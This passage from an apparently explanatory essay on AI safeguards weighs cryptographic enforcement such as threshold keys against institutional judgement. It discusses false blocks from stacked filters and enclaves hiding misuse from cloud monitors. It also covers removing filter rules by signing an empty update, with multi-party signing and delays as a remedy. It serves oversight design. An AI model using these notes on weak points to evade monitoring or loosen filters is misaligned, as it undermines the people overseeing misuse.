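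Extra layers also have drawbacks. If three independent filters each wrongly block 1% of honest users, together they block almost 3%. One layer can weaken another, as when an enclave hides a customer's activity from the cloud company that is supposed to watch for misuse.

### Whether to rely on mathematics or institutions

Some people argue that only mathematics can protect against a change of government or owner. A promise binds the people who made it, and nobody can know who will run a company or a ministry in 20 years. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new leader drops a promise, it has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, a month after the American government relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. Neither had to break a law. With a threshold key, a new owner who takes over one share still needs the agreement of the other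 holders. Mathematics can also fail, but outside experts can study a hardness assumption in public, which they can't do with a leader's future intentions.

The opposing view is that mathematics only enforces rules, which institutions still have to write, update and sometimes override. Cankaya and colleagues designed a way to verify a data centre's work, but they leave open which work states should allow. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors can prove that a model scored below a limit on a risk test, someone has to judge whether that limit addresses the danger. The chikungunya case shows why such judgement matters. The research could have helped to develop a vaccine, and the application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. A proof that the filter ran correctly would not have revealed that link. Someone must also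 have the power to make exceptions, because a vaccine laboratory might urgently need a normally forbidden answer during an epidemic.

The choice of safeguard depends on how often a rule has to change and how far the people who would change it can be trusted. A rule that five of nine organisations must agree before anyone decrypts a model could last for decades, so it suits cryptographic enforcement. A list of dangerous laboratory techniques may need to be revised by experts every month.

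Anyone who can sign updates to a filter can remove its rules by signing an empty version. A developer could require several organisations to sign each update, and could hold any change that loosens the filter for, say, 30 days so that auditors have time to object. Changes that tighten the filter could take effect at once, since attackers may already be exploiting the gaps they close. Auditors would then have to check that each change described as tightening the filter does so.
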